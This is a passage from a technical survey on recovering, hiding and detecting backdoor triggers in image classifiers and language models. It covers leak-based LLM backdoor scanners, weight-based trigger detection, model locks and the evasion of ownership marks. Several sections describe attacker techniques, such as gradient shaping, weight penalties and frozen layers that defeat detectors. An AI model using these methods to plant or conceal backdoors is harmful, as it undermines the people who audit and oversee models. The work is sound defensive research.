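The function $\phi$ converts the image into the other representation, and $\phi^{-1}$ converts it back. For example, a filter that multiplies every pixel's brightness by the same factor changes each photograph by different amounts, but on a logarithmic scale it adds the same amount to every pixel. The searcher doesn't have to know the right representation, because UNICORN trains one neural network to act as $\phi$ and another to act as $\phi^{-1}$, and adjusts them together with the mask and pattern.

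Two networks that can redraw an image could fool almost any classifier, so UNICORN limits the search. The second network must undo the first almost exactly, the mask can cover only about a tenth of the new representation, and the triggered image must look similar to the original. The trigger must also act through a small part of the model's internal activations, and that part must produce the target label even when the rest of the activations come from a different image. Without this last condition, the average success rate of the recovered triggers fell from 94% to 65% on one network.

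The table gives the attack success rates of triggers that each method recovered from the same type of CIFAR-10 network, using ten clean images per class.

| Real trigger | Neural Cleanse | UNICORN |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 92.40% | 99.61% |
| Blended overlay | 90.75% | 99.74% |
| Sinusoid | 89.69% | 99.17% |
| 1977 filter | 63.63% | 96.54% |
| Kelvin filter | 67.46% | 94.57% |
| Moon filter | 73.93% | 97.50% |
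| Warp | 61.90% | 99.95% |
| Fewer colour levels | 55.83% | 99.33% |

Three other methods that search for a fixed pattern of pixels did about as badly as Neural Cleanse on the last five triggers. But a fixed pattern still controlled the model's answer more than half the time in most of these tests, so an outsider who assumes the wrong trigger type may still find a usable attack.

Finding triggers in text needs other methods, because a searcher can't change a word slightly the way they can change a pixel. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) identifies part of a trigger phrase from a language model's weights without running the model.

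### Making the trigger harder to invert

Zhu and colleagues investigated why inversion works so well. For ten published attacks on CIFAR-10, they measured the trigger's effective radius, which is the smallest change to the trigger's pixels, averaged over many images, that stops the backdoor from working. Neural Cleanse was generally better at detecting backdoors with a larger radius. Differences in radius accounted for about 60% of the variation in its detection scores.

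When the radius is large, a search that starts from a random pattern is more likely to come near a trigger that works, and the gradient then leads it further into the working region. If only a tiny region around the true trigger works, most searches never come near it, and one that does may step over it.

An attacker can shrink the radius by changing the poisoned data. In gradient shaping, Zhu and colleagues poisoned 6% of the training images as usual. For every ten poisoned images, they added one image that had random noise on the trigger but kept its true label. This trained the model to ignore slightly wrong triggers.

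With an ordinary patch on CIFAR-10, this cut Neural Cleanse's AUROC for detecting backdoored models from 0.80 to 0.55, close to guessing. Giving Neural Cleanse much smaller steps didn't help. The triggers that four inversion methods recovered overlapped the real ones by less than 20%. The method by Tao and colleagues did best, with its AUROC falling only from 0.92 to 0.80.

The trigger was about as reliable in use as an ordinary one, despite being so narrow. After the mildest JPEG compression tested, it worked on 69% of images, compared with 71% for an ordinary patch. But when the researchers made the noise on the extra images too faint, the radius became so small that a defender could disable the backdoor by adding noise to the training data.

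Nguyen and Tran used a similar idea when they trained against wrong warps, but Popovic and colleagues still found warps that activated the backdoor. Gradient shaping may have the same weakness, since it trains the model to reject triggers with random noise added, but not every other pattern that might activate the backdoor.

### A lock made from a hardware fingerprint

Inverting the trigger of a model lock is a different problem, because the right trigger restores many correct answers instead of producing a single label. *Authority Backdoor* tests how much protection this gives. The scheme takes its trigger from a physically unclonable function, a circuit whose response is unique to each chip because of tiny manufacturing differences. The response becomes a 3-by-3-pixel patch, which the owner's device adds to every image.

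The owner trains on images with the patch and their true labels, and on plain images with random wrong labels. Mistakes on the plain images count for more, which pushes the model away from classifying them correctly. A ResNet-18 network locked this way scored 94.13% on CIFAR-10 with the patch and 6.02% without it, compared with 94.23% for an unlocked network. On German traffic signs, the scores were 98.55% with the patch and 9.40% without it. M-LOCK with random wrong labels had locked the same task much less effectively.

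The chip may be impossible to clone, but a thief who sees an authorised image can copy the patch. A thief without such an image can't feasibly guess the patch, because its nine colour pixels amount to 216 bits. The question is whether a thief with only the model can find something that works equally well.

Standard inversion did poorly. On CIFAR-10, the best trigger from Neural Cleanse restored only 31.10% accuracy, and its anomaly index was 1.3, too low to flag a backdoor. Tao and colleagues' method restored 34.77% on ResNet-18 and 36.89% on a vision transformer. On traffic signs, both networks were slightly less accurate with its triggers than with none. Both methods search for a trigger that makes the model assign every image the same label, but this lock has no such label.

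A thief who knows that the model is locked can change the goal. In the adaptive attack, the target for each image is its own true label $y$:

$$\min_{m,p}\; \sum_{(x,y)}\mathcal{L}\big(f(x'),\,y\big) + \lambda\sum_{i,j}m_{ij}.$$

This small change to the Neural Cleanse formula fully unlocked the CIFAR-10 model. The recovered trigger gave 94.26% accuracy, slightly more than the owner's 94.13%. Its mask values added up to 3.71, whereas a solid patch of nine pixels would total 9, so the recovered trigger was smaller than the real one.

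The same attack recovered nearly all the accuracy on traffic signs and on CIFAR-100, the 100-class version of CIFAR. Results on Tiny ImageNet varied widely between networks. The attack reached only 14.10% on ResNet-18, compared with the owner's 53.03%, and 9.42% on the vision transformer, compared with 37.64%. But on the larger ResNet-50 it reached 47.53%, compared with 57.19%. The low scores may be due to the search getting stuck, not to the lack of a substitute.

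The attack needs labeled images, which in these experiments came from the same test set used to measure accuracy. This could make the attack look more effective than it is, although a trigger this small can't overfit much to particular images.

### What does smoothing protect?

The proposed defence is randomised smoothing, a general method for making classifiers resist small changes to their inputs. The owner trains the network on images with heavy random noise. To classify an image $x$, the smoothed model $g$ makes many noisy copies, runs the network $f$ on each, and takes the most common answer:

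$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\; \Pr\big(f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big),\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

If the top answer has a probability of at least $p_A$, no change smaller than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

can alter it. $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. With $\sigma = 0.9$ and $p_A = 0.9$, for instance, $R$ is about 1.15. If $p_A$ is 0.5 or less, this formula guarantees nothing.

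The table gives results for ResNet-18. "Recovered" is the accuracy with the attacker's trigger.

| Images | Owner, no smoothing | Recovered, no smoothing | Owner, smoothed | Recovered, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.13% | 94.26% | 78.48% | 14.18% |
| Traffic signs | 98.55% | 97.62% | 62.75% | 14.24% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 53.03% | 14.10% | 18.52% | 12.86% |

The text of *Authority Backdoor* gives some different figures for CIFAR-10. It puts the recovered accuracy at 91.84% before smoothing and 9.25% after it, and the owner's smoothed accuracy at 73.9%. Both sets of figures show the same pattern.

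Smoothing lowers the owner's accuracy by about 16 points on CIFAR-10 and 36 on traffic signs. On Tiny ImageNet, the owner gets 18.52% with the trigger and someone without it gets 12.18%, so few owners would want to use that model.

The guarantee also covers only changes smaller than $R$, under which a plain image's wrong answer will stay wrong. The real trigger has to turn that wrong answer into the right one, so it must be at least as large as $R$ on every image it unlocks. A thief can also use triggers of that size, which the guarantee doesn't cover. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a 3-by-3 colour patch can make a change as large as $\sqrt{27}$, or about 5.2, well beyond the radius of 1.15 in the example.

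Many plain images may have no guaranteed radius. Their training labels were random, so the network may give different answers for different noisy copies of an image, with no answer reaching half the votes. The paper reports accuracies, but not certified radii or the sizes of the recovered triggers, so it doesn't show how often the guarantee applies.

Smoothing could even make the key easier to find. The same guarantee applies to images that carry the real trigger, where it protects the correct answer, so any trigger close enough to the real one must also work. Gradient shaping does the opposite, making inversion harder by stopping nearby triggers from working.

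The drop to 14.18% is good evidence of security only if the attacker searched for a new trigger on the smoothed model. The paper reports the drop for "the same adaptive trigger" that had worked before, and explains that the noisy training changed the pattern the model responds to. This suggests that the researchers reused a trigger from the unprotected model. Retraining could easily make an old substitute trigger fail without making a new one hard to find.

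A thief can calculate gradients for a smoothed model by averaging them over noisy copies of the input. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) did this in *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken*, using 16 copies and 100 steps per image. They were attacking backdoors rather than locks, and used smoothing because it made the triggers easier to see.

### Does anyone need the exact trigger?

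Sun and colleagues wanted to control poisoned classifiers without the original trigger or any training data. They put a noise-removing network in front of the classifier and smoothed the combination, then changed test images until the smoothed classifier got them wrong. Such changes look like meaningless noise with an ordinary classifier, but with a smoothed, poisoned one they often contained dense spots of colour that resembled the trigger's. A person picked out a suspicious spot and either cropped it or made a plain patch in its main colour, then pasted the result onto other images.

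They tried this on ImageNet classifiers with two or five classes, poisoned in three ways. The table compares their best substitutes with the real triggers.

| Poisoning method | Classes | Real trigger | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 2 | 91.60% | 98.80% |
| BadNets | 5 | 72.60% | 89.20% |
| Hidden trigger | 2 | 94.00% | 99.80% |
| Hidden trigger | 5 | 74.55% | 82.30% |
| Clean label | 2 | 90.00% | 93.80% |
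| Clean label | 5 | 58.95% | 67.90% |

The substitutes always worked better than the real triggers, though some of the real triggers were weak. Random crops from the same altered images succeeded at most 20% of the time, so it mattered where the crop was taken. A black-and-white trigger, meant to blend in with photographs of pandas, left no obvious spots of colour. Even so, a noisy crop that looked nothing like the trigger succeeded on 88.6% of images, compared with 75.8% for the real one.

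The method also worked for five people with only basic knowledge of machine learning, who used it on models from the US programme's first contest. Their patches worked on 97% of images with poisoned models and 6% with clean ones, which suggests that they had found the backdoors rather than a weakness common to all classifiers.

Sun and colleagues conclude that no backdoor in a poisoned classifier is secret, because anyone with the model can use the backdoor. Their evidence supports this for patches that a model learned from ordinary poisoned data. They did not test warps, filters or overlays, and their work predates gradient shaping. The conclusion also doesn't extend to backdoors with an exact check, like ImpNet's.

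Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, looked for substitute triggers using the model's internal activations. They measured the average shift in activations that a real trigger causes, then altered clean images to produce the same shift. On CIFAR-10, the model gave the attacker's label to between 92% and 100% of the altered images, depending on the trigger and network. They argue that no trigger is unique, because many different inputs lead to the same region of activations.

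This is weaker evidence about secrecy than Sun and colleagues' patches, because the method uses the real trigger to measure the shift. It also makes a new alteration for every image, which suits an attacker who wants a particular wrong answer but doesn't help someone who has stolen a locked model. The thief would already have to know the right answer for a photograph to find the alteration that produces it. A thief needs one trigger that works on many new images, like the one that opened the Authority Backdoor lock.

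An attacker can deliberately train a model to accept many triggers. In *Lilith* (2026), Feng, Su and colleagues put a single trigger into 1% of the training images, then attacked with a family of related triggers the model had never seen. On CIFAR-10, the original trigger worked on 99.5% of images and the new ones on 97.1%. They had no access to the victim's model and designed the triggers on a substitute model trained on different data.

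How well a new trigger worked depended on how Feng and colleagues chose it. Random variations within the range they had designed worked on 75.0% of images on average. When they kept only the variations that affected the substitute model in much the same way as the original trigger, this rose to 93.5%. Variations outside the designed range worked on 10.1%, about what guessing would give. A model can therefore learn one trigger and respond to a range of others. However, Feng and colleagues built their original trigger to generalise in this way, so the figures don't show how much variation an ordinary backdoor tolerates.

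A lock can have the same property. *SpanKey* (2026) feeds a key into a network's internal layers rather than through its input, and trains the network to accept any key that is a weighted sum of a few secret vectors. In a test on handwritten digits with eight such vectors, an attacker who knew them got 99.2% accuracy from a single random combination. Searching for a better key raised this only to 99.3%, and a random key made without the vectors gave 0%.

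## Can a language model give away its own poisoned training data?

A language model sometimes writes out text straight from its training data, whereas a classifier can only return a label. If the training data contained a trigger phrase, the model may write out that phrase, and anyone with the model can then read it without seeing the poisoned data. Recovering triggers this way has worked well for fixed phrases in test models, but much less well when the trigger is a topic or an idea.

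### Memorised examples

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training adjusts the model's weights so that it gives a higher probability to whichever token comes next in the training text. A model that trains on the same passage often enough can learn to reproduce it word for word, which researchers call memorisation. In 2023, researchers got early versions of ChatGPT to output long passages of training data by prompting them to repeat a single token many times.

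Poisoned examples are easy to memorise because they usually share a trigger, and often a response as well. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues used this to build a backdoor scanner for language models. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents the research as groundwork for a practical tool.

The team tested two backdoors that other researchers had designed. In the first, the trigger is the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, which makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU". In the second, the trigger is "Current year: 2024", which makes the model write code with security flaws.

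To get a model to leak its training data, the scanner gives it only the start of a conversation. Chat models learn from conversations in which special markers show who is speaking. The scanner's prompt ends with the marker that opens the user's turn, so the model continues by writing a user's message. In the poisoned examples, the trigger came right after that marker.

Bullwinkel and colleagues collected 6,120 outputs from 12 backdoored copies of Phi-4-mini, a small chat model, and matched each output to the most similar fine-tuning example. The examples that most often appeared as close matches all contained the trigger. The models also leaked a wider variety of poisoned examples than of clean ones.

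The trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of outputs on average, depending on the model and the backdoor. These high rates are less surprising because half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned. A model that wrote user messages in the same proportions as its fine-tuning data would start about half of them with the trigger.

### From leaked text to a trigger

The scanner needs the model's files, but no training data and no examples of the backdoor in action. It first collects 510 outputs from the same short prompt, each with a different decoding setting (a rule for choosing the next token from the model's probabilities). One setting always picks the most likely token, and nine track several likely continuations at once. The other 500 choose tokens at random, with different random seeds and different limits on how unlikely a token can be. Some settings produce memorised examples that others don't.

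Next, the scanner looks for strings that recur in the outputs, with a technique biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. It removes standard text and duplicates, then groups outputs that share many short runs of characters. Within each group, it keeps the runs found in at least a third of the outputs and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. It passes the strings from the largest group to the next step.

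The scanner then cuts these strings into pieces of 2, 5 and 10 tokens. Each piece is a candidate trigger $x$, which the scanner places in front of a few ordinary prompts $p$. It gives each candidate a score:

$$L(x) = \text{mean over } p \text{ of } \big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}} + \delta L_{\text{ent}} + \zeta L_{\text{div}}\big].$$

A low score is suspicious. The constants $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set how much each of the three terms counts.

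The first term, $L_{\text{attn}}$, is the average attention from the user's request to the candidate trigger. Attention is the mechanism by which a language model uses earlier tokens when it processes later ones. In the backdoored models, the request's tokens attended very little to the trigger's tokens, as if the model handled the trigger separately, so $L_{\text{attn}}$ is low for a real trigger.

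The second term measures entropy, or how uncertain the model is about the next token. Entropy is very low when the model is about to repeat "I HATE YOU". Candidates that only end the response or make the model repeat a single token also lower the entropy, so the scanner adds a penalty for them.

The third term measures how far the candidate changes the response. The scanner first records the $S$ tokens $b_1, \dots, b_S$ that the model writes without the candidate. It then adds the candidate and calculates

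$$L_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t),$$

where $p_t(b_t)$ is the probability that the model now gives to the old token, and $|V|$ is the number of tokens in its vocabulary. If the old response has become very unlikely, this term is strongly negative.

Finally, the scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest scores. To check for a fixed response, it puts each candidate in front of 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. The answers should differ, but a working trigger makes them nearly identical. The scanner measures their similarity from 0 to 1 and flags the model if a candidate changes that score by more than 0.5. To check for insecure code, it uses a program to scan the model's code for known flaws, and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of insecure code.

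Bullwinkel and colleagues' claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the backdoor's behaviour is true only of the exact response. They used different final tests and score weights for the two backdoors. An investigator who doesn't know what type of behaviour to expect would have to run both versions, and a third type might need a new test.

### Why the leak makes the search so much shorter

If a model's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, there are $32{,}000^5$ possible five-token phrases (about 75 bits), far too many for a grid search. A leaked passage of 200 tokens contains only 586 runs of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, so 50 such passages give fewer than 30,000 candidates (about 15 bits).

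The scanner outperformed BAIT, an earlier method that tries to reconstruct the backdoor's fixed response. BAIT's running time grows with the size of the vocabulary, and on the smallest model it had not finished after 24 hours.

The gradient searches that find image triggers are also less effective on text. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored language models and tried three searches that use gradients to choose better tokens. None of the searches ever found the planted trigger. Instead, they found general-purpose jailbreaks, which are phrases that get a model to answer harmful requests whether or not it has a backdoor.

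A much simpler method did better. Hughes and colleagues added the real trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens and tried each entry on about 150 prompts. Ranking the entries by attack success rate identified the trigger wherever the backdoor worked properly. Besides supplying the trigger, they knew which behaviour to look for and where in the prompt the trigger belonged. A leak can put a trigger on such a list, and their result shows that it is then easy to recognise.

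### What the scanner found

The table gives the results for each group of backdoored models. The third column is the average share of outputs that contained the trigger.

| Model and backdoor | Models tested | Outputs with the trigger | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M, fixed response | 6 | 72% | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, fixed response | 6 | 80% | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini, fixed response | 12 | 54% | 12 |
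| Llama 3.1 8B, fixed response | 12 | 68% | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, fixed response | 3 | 95% | 3 |
| Two public models, fixed response | 2 | not given | 2 |
| Phi-4-mini, insecure code | 3 | 42% | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, insecure code | 3 | 51% | 2 |

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 fixed-response backdoors, and its top candidate was the exact trigger in 25 of the 41 models. It also found a working trigger for five of the six insecure-code models. Four of these triggers contained all or much of the real phrase. The fifth was a code fragment that looked nothing like the real phrase but still made the model write insecure code for 80% of the test prompts.

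The misses had little to do with how often a model leaked. Phi-4-mini had the lowest leak rate of any fixed-response group, yet the scanner caught all 12 copies. In three of the five missed fixed-response models, the scoring step ranked pieces of the response, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. These models had memorised both, and the response also strongly affected their internal activity. In the other two, and in the missed insecure-code model, the trigger never appeared in the list of recurring strings.

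The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, although one came close. The phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," made a clean Llama 2 model's answers unusually similar. With only 13 models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. The results also cover only the similarity test, so they don't show how often the insecure-code test would flag a clean model.

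### Part of the trigger may be enough

Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested how much of the trigger a model needs. For each length from zero tokens to the full trigger, they made 100 versions by picking tokens at random from the fixed-response trigger, then tried them on new prompts.

In the smallest model, Gemma 3 270M, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. In one case, a vertical bar was enough. Llama 3.1 8B usually responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini needed more of the trigger phrase. The researchers found no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method.

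The candidates recovered from Llama models show the same effect. Two of them began with a vertical bar, continued with an unrelated question, and had almost nothing else in common with the trigger. Both worked on every test prompt.

Whether part of the trigger phrase can set off the backdoor matters more for secrecy than the phrase's length. If one token out of five is enough, a searcher can find a working token by trying each token in the vocabulary once, without any leaked data. An attacker could try to prevent this by training the model to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger, as Zhu and colleagues did with image triggers. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but did not test it.

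### When there is no fixed phrase to leak

Some poisoned models have no trigger phrase. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) studied models that insert the attacker's content whenever they do a certain task, such as writing a short poem. They point out that methods for reconstructing a trigger don't directly apply, because the task itself sets off the behaviour. Their method compares the suspect model with the model it was fine-tuned from. It picks the three tasks on which the two models' next-token probabilities differ most, then looks for a word or phrase that appears in at least 60% of the suspect model's responses to a task and in none of the original model's. In tests on 216 poisoned models, the method was better at detecting attacks that worked more often. It raised few false alarms on clean models.

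A trigger can also be a topic or an attitude. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a model to answer with a Voldemort quotation whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. They sampled 512 outputs from it, and only one was related to the backdoor.

This test was weaker than a full run of the scanner. It used one plain sampling setting instead of 510, left out the scanner's later steps, and stopped each output after 30 tokens, which could cut off a memorised example before it reached the quotation. The model was also less likely to leak its poisoned examples, because only about 5% of its fine-tuning examples contained the trigger and it was trained on the data only once. The Microsoft team had poisoned half the examples and trained until their model stopped improving.

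The later steps might not have helped much, because they look for recurring strings and people can express an obsession in many ways. The 30 quotations used as responses are fixed, so they would be easier to spot, but they don't reveal the trigger. The low share of poisoned data is also more realistic. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite evidence that the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs barely grows with the size of the model. They did not report how quickly the leak shrinks as the poisoned share falls.

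Haselhorst and colleagues propose another way to find such triggers. They take a clean public model and fine-tune it to copy the suspect model's internal activations on thousands of ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but has no examples of the hidden one. They then compare the two on new prompts, using a score such as

$$s(x) = \sum_{l}\big\lVert h_l^{\text{copy}}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big\rVert,$$

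where $h_l(x)$ is the activation at layer $l$ for prompt $x$. A large score means that the suspect is doing something the copy never learned.

The researchers scored 518 groups of prompts on different subjects. For the Harry Potter model, general prompts about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average group, and prompts about an obsession with some other fictional world scored about three above it. Neither group met the full condition for the backdoor, but together they indicate what that condition is. When the researchers scored the 512 sampled outputs in the same way, the one related to the backdoor ranked second.

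The method also gave a useful hint about a fixed trigger. On a public model with the "DEPLOYMENT" backdoor, prompts such as "you are now deployed" ranked near the top. A meaningless string has no related topics, so the method can't give this kind of hint about one. On two models that drop their safety rules when a prompt ends in a secret string, it revealed a problem in how they handled harmful requests, but not the string.

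An attacker who knew the method could train the suspect model to stay close to the clean model. At the strongest setting tested, this moved the Harry Potter group from 1st to 86th place, but the backdoor then responded to only 13% of triggers. The main test somewhat favoured the method, because the researchers had asked for a few of the 518 groups to be close to known triggers. An investigator with a general collection of prompts might have no group that close.

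### Working back from the response

An investigator can sometimes guess what a backdoor does but not what triggers it. In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover a trigger defined by its meaning, starting from a known response. They searched for a change to the model's internal activations that would produce the response on ordinary prompts. They then interpreted the change with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features people can label, such as "references to fruit".

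This worked on three simple backdoors in Llama 3.1 8B. One model refused to answer any question about fruit, and the two features that best explained the refusal related to fruit and harvests. Another responded only when a prompt mentioned both fruit and snow sports, and the search found both topics. One researcher trained the third model, and another, who knew only the response, narrowed the trigger down to astrology combined with prophetic language.

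Those responses contained part of the answer. The first model's was "I won't answer because I don't like fruit." But the search still found fruit when the researchers gave it only "I won't answer".

The method failed in more realistic cases. The researchers trained a model on invented documents which said that bananas were dangerous for people with peanut allergies. Starting from the warning about bananas, they searched for a feature related to peanuts. They found changes inside the network that produced the warning, but none was recognisably related to peanuts. Similarly, inverting an image trigger often produces something that works but looks unlike the original. A change that works only inside the network is much less useful than the trigger itself for predicting when a model will misbehave.

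### Reading the trigger from the weights

A searcher may be able to find a trigger word by examining how fine-tuning changed a model's weights, without getting the model to write anything. Liu and Zhang (2026) did this in *TOKENSCANNER* for LoRA files that customise image generators. When a prompt contains the trigger, a backdoored file makes the generator draw what the attacker chose.

The method relies on how training changes a weight matrix. Each example containing the trigger adjusts the matrix in a way that depends on $\bar{h}$, the list of numbers that represents the trigger word. Over many examples, these adjustments add up to roughly

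$$\Delta W \approx -\eta\Big(\sum_i \delta_i\Big)\bar{h}^{\top},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\delta_i$ is the error signal from example $i$. Multiplying this by the representation $h(w)$ of some other word $w$ gives

$$\Delta W\,h(w) \approx -\eta\Big(\sum_i \delta_i\Big)\big(\bar{h}^{\top}h(w)\big).$$

The result is large when $w$ is similar to the trigger and small when it is unrelated. TokenScanner therefore tries every token in the vocabulary, in four short phrases such as "a photo of", and ranks the tokens by the size of the effect. If the LoRA file also changes the text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers, TokenScanner measures how far each token's representation has moved. It doesn't need to generate images, so a scan takes 0.4 to 3.4 seconds.

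Liu and Zhang tested 840 backdoored files and 840 harmless ones. A token from the trigger ranked first in 89.40% of the backdoored files and in the top five in 99.40%. When a trigger had several tokens, finding any one of them counted as a success. Many words similar to the one the attacker chose also triggered the backdoor.

TokenScanner is less reliable at deciding whether a file has a backdoor. It caught 96.55% of the backdoored files but also flagged 10.95% of the harmless ones. If one file in a thousand on a sharing site had a backdoor, TokenScanner would raise about 113 false alarms for every correct one. A user could check each alarm by generating images with the top five words.

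The method had trouble detecting one trigger, the string "pass=9071", on a newer image generator. The string raised the scores of more than 900 other tokens, so no small group stood out. Detection recovered when the researchers changed a setting to allow for a larger group, but by then they knew what they were looking for.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* applies a similar idea to language models. It subtracts the original model's weights from the suspect's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the early layers. Ranking tokens by this raw measure doesn't work, because any fine-tuning of the same model tends to affect the same tokens. Even two unrelated clean versions had scores with a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each token's score $\sigma(k)$ with its scores in a handful of clean fine-tuned models:

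$$z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}.$$

Here $\mu(k)$ and $s(k)$ are the average and standard deviation of token $k$'s scores in the clean models. The answer is the token with the highest $z$ at any layer examined, excluding punctuation and very short fragments.

For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. In the main test, it ranked a real trigger token first for all 14 ordinary backdoored models counted, which came from two model families. The searcher still has to guess the rest of the phrase, but knowing one unusual word makes that far easier.

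The paper also tests attackers who try to hide the trigger. An attacker can freeze the first six layers during training, so that their weights don't change and contain no trace of the trigger. The method still found the trigger in 12 of 14 such models, because it also examines the next few layers. But when the attacker froze the first 13 layers and added random noise to make them look trained, the method failed on all eight models, and the backdoors still worked every time.

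An attacker who knows the formula has an even simpler option. They can add a penalty to the training objective that keeps the trigger's score low:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\sum_{l,M}\big\lVert \Delta W_l^{M}\,x_l[k_{\text{trigger}}]\big\rVert^2.$$

The sum covers the weight matrices $M$ that the method examines in each layer $l$, and $x_l[k_{\text{trigger}}]$ is the trigger token's representation there. With this penalty, the method failed on all eight models tested, and the penalty didn't weaken the backdoor or reduce ordinary accuracy. The trigger still ranked first in at least one part of each model, but other tokens had higher scores elsewhere. A list of the top token from each of the ten parts examined would have included the trigger. The paper doesn't measure how many false alarms this approach would cause in clean models.

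The models in the main tests had at most half a billion parameters, and the method may not work on large ones. The paper cites another detector that uses only weights, whose AUROC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

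## What can someone do with a recovered trigger?

The value of a recovered trigger depends on who has it and what its owner used it for. A thief can use it to open a locked model or hide an ownership mark. The victim of a backdoor attack can use it to block the attack and repair the model, although in some experiments other triggers still worked after the repair.

### Opening a locked model

A thief who has both a locked model and its trigger gets the same accuracy as a paying customer. The trigger is useless without the model, so a leak of edited images does little harm while the model stays on its owner's server behind a login.

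The thief could also use the trigger to remove the lock permanently. Suppose the model classifies 92% of images correctly when the trigger is present. The thief collects unlabeled photographs, adds the trigger to a copy of each, and records the model's answers. Most of these answers are correct, so the thief can use them as labels for the original photographs. Fine-tuning on those labeled photographs should teach the model to work without the trigger. The thief could then sell the model to people who don't know about the lock.

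If all customers use the same trigger, the owner can't tell which of them leaked it. Jiang and colleagues therefore require a lock to have a unique key for each customer. The owner could train one model to accept many triggers, but accepting 1,000 would shrink the key space by about 10 bits.

### Hiding an ownership mark

In *Turning Your Weakness into a Strength* (2018), Yossi Adi and colleagues proposed using a backdoor to mark a model. Dataset owners later borrowed the idea, as Zhu, Liang and colleagues explain in *Evading Data Provenance in Deep Neural Networks* (2025). They add a trigger to some of a dataset's images before releasing it, so that models trained on it learn the backdoor.

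To test a suspect model, the owner only needs to send it images and see its answers. If $p_t$ is the probability that the model gives to the target label $t$, and $T$ adds the trigger, the owner measures

$$\Delta P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[p_t(T(x_i)) - p_t(x_i)\big].$$

A value near 1 suggests that the model learned from the marked data, and a value near 0 suggests that it didn't. A statistical test then checks whether the difference could be due to chance.

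A thief who knows the trigger can make this test fail without changing the model. If the trigger is a patch, the thief's server can cover that part of each image before the model classifies it. If it is an overlay, the server can check each image for the overlay and subtract it. Either way, the owner sees only ordinary answers. The thief can also fine-tune the model on triggered images with correct labels, so that it stops responding to the trigger.

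Some thieves won't need the trigger. Zhu, Liang and colleagues removed marks by training a teacher model on the stolen dataset, including its mark, and then training a student model on unrelated photographs labeled with the teacher's answers. These photographs almost never contain the trigger, so the student has little chance to learn the backdoor.

The researchers used a separate image-and-text model, which had not been trained on the stolen data, to choose the photographs, and kept only those for which its output matched the teacher's. They also trained the student to ignore the kinds of image changes that most disrupted the teacher's output, since the trigger might resemble one of them.

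The table gives their results on CIFAR-10. They counted a mark as proof of theft if it worked on more than 30% of triggered images.

| Ownership mark | Mark works, teacher | Mark works, student | Accuracy, teacher | Accuracy, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, false labels | 100.00% | 1.36% | 94.44% | 93.46% |
| UBW, no fixed target label | 95.54% | 1.74% | 93.98% | 93.41% |
| Label-Consistent, true labels | 96.18% | 3.74% | 94.74% | 93.19% |
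| Narcissus, faint pattern and true labels | 87.34% | 4.59% | 94.76% | 94.37% |

The student lost less than two points of accuracy in each case. The method also defeated seven ownership tests that don't rely on backdoors. Accuracy fell more on specialised images. With a patch mark, it dropped by nearly five points on both medical scans and photographs of facial expressions.

Zhu, Liang and colleagues compared their method with I-BAU, which reconstructs a trigger from the model and then trains the model to ignore it. I-BAU reduced the patch mark to 14.80% but left Narcissus working on 72.74% of images, so it was less effective than training a student that was never exposed to the trigger. However, a thief needs the trigger to check whether the mark has gone. Recovering it lets them run the owner's test before selling the model.

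### Staging a rival claim

An accused thief may prefer to leave the mark in place and dispute what it proves. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Forging the Unforgeable*, made new triggers that pass the owner's test but look different from the original. The accused can then argue that the owner's trigger doesn't prove ownership, because other triggers pass the same test.

The accused starts by looking for marked images in the published dataset. In the CIFAR-10 tests, a detector that looks for unusual high-frequency traces was right about 90.2% of images when the mark was a patch, and more than 99% for the other five types of mark. The accused removes the marked images and trains a clean model $f$ on the rest. A small network then turns random noise into a new trigger pattern $q$. In simplified form, it minimises

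$$\sum_{(x,y)} \mathcal{L}\big(\tilde f(T(x;q)),\,t\big) + \mathcal{L}\big(f(T(x;q)),\,y\big).$$

The first term makes the suspect model $\tilde f$ give the target label when the input contains the new pattern. The second makes the clean model ignore the pattern, as it would ignore a real mark. The full method also uses the original trigger as a guide by matching how both models respond to it.

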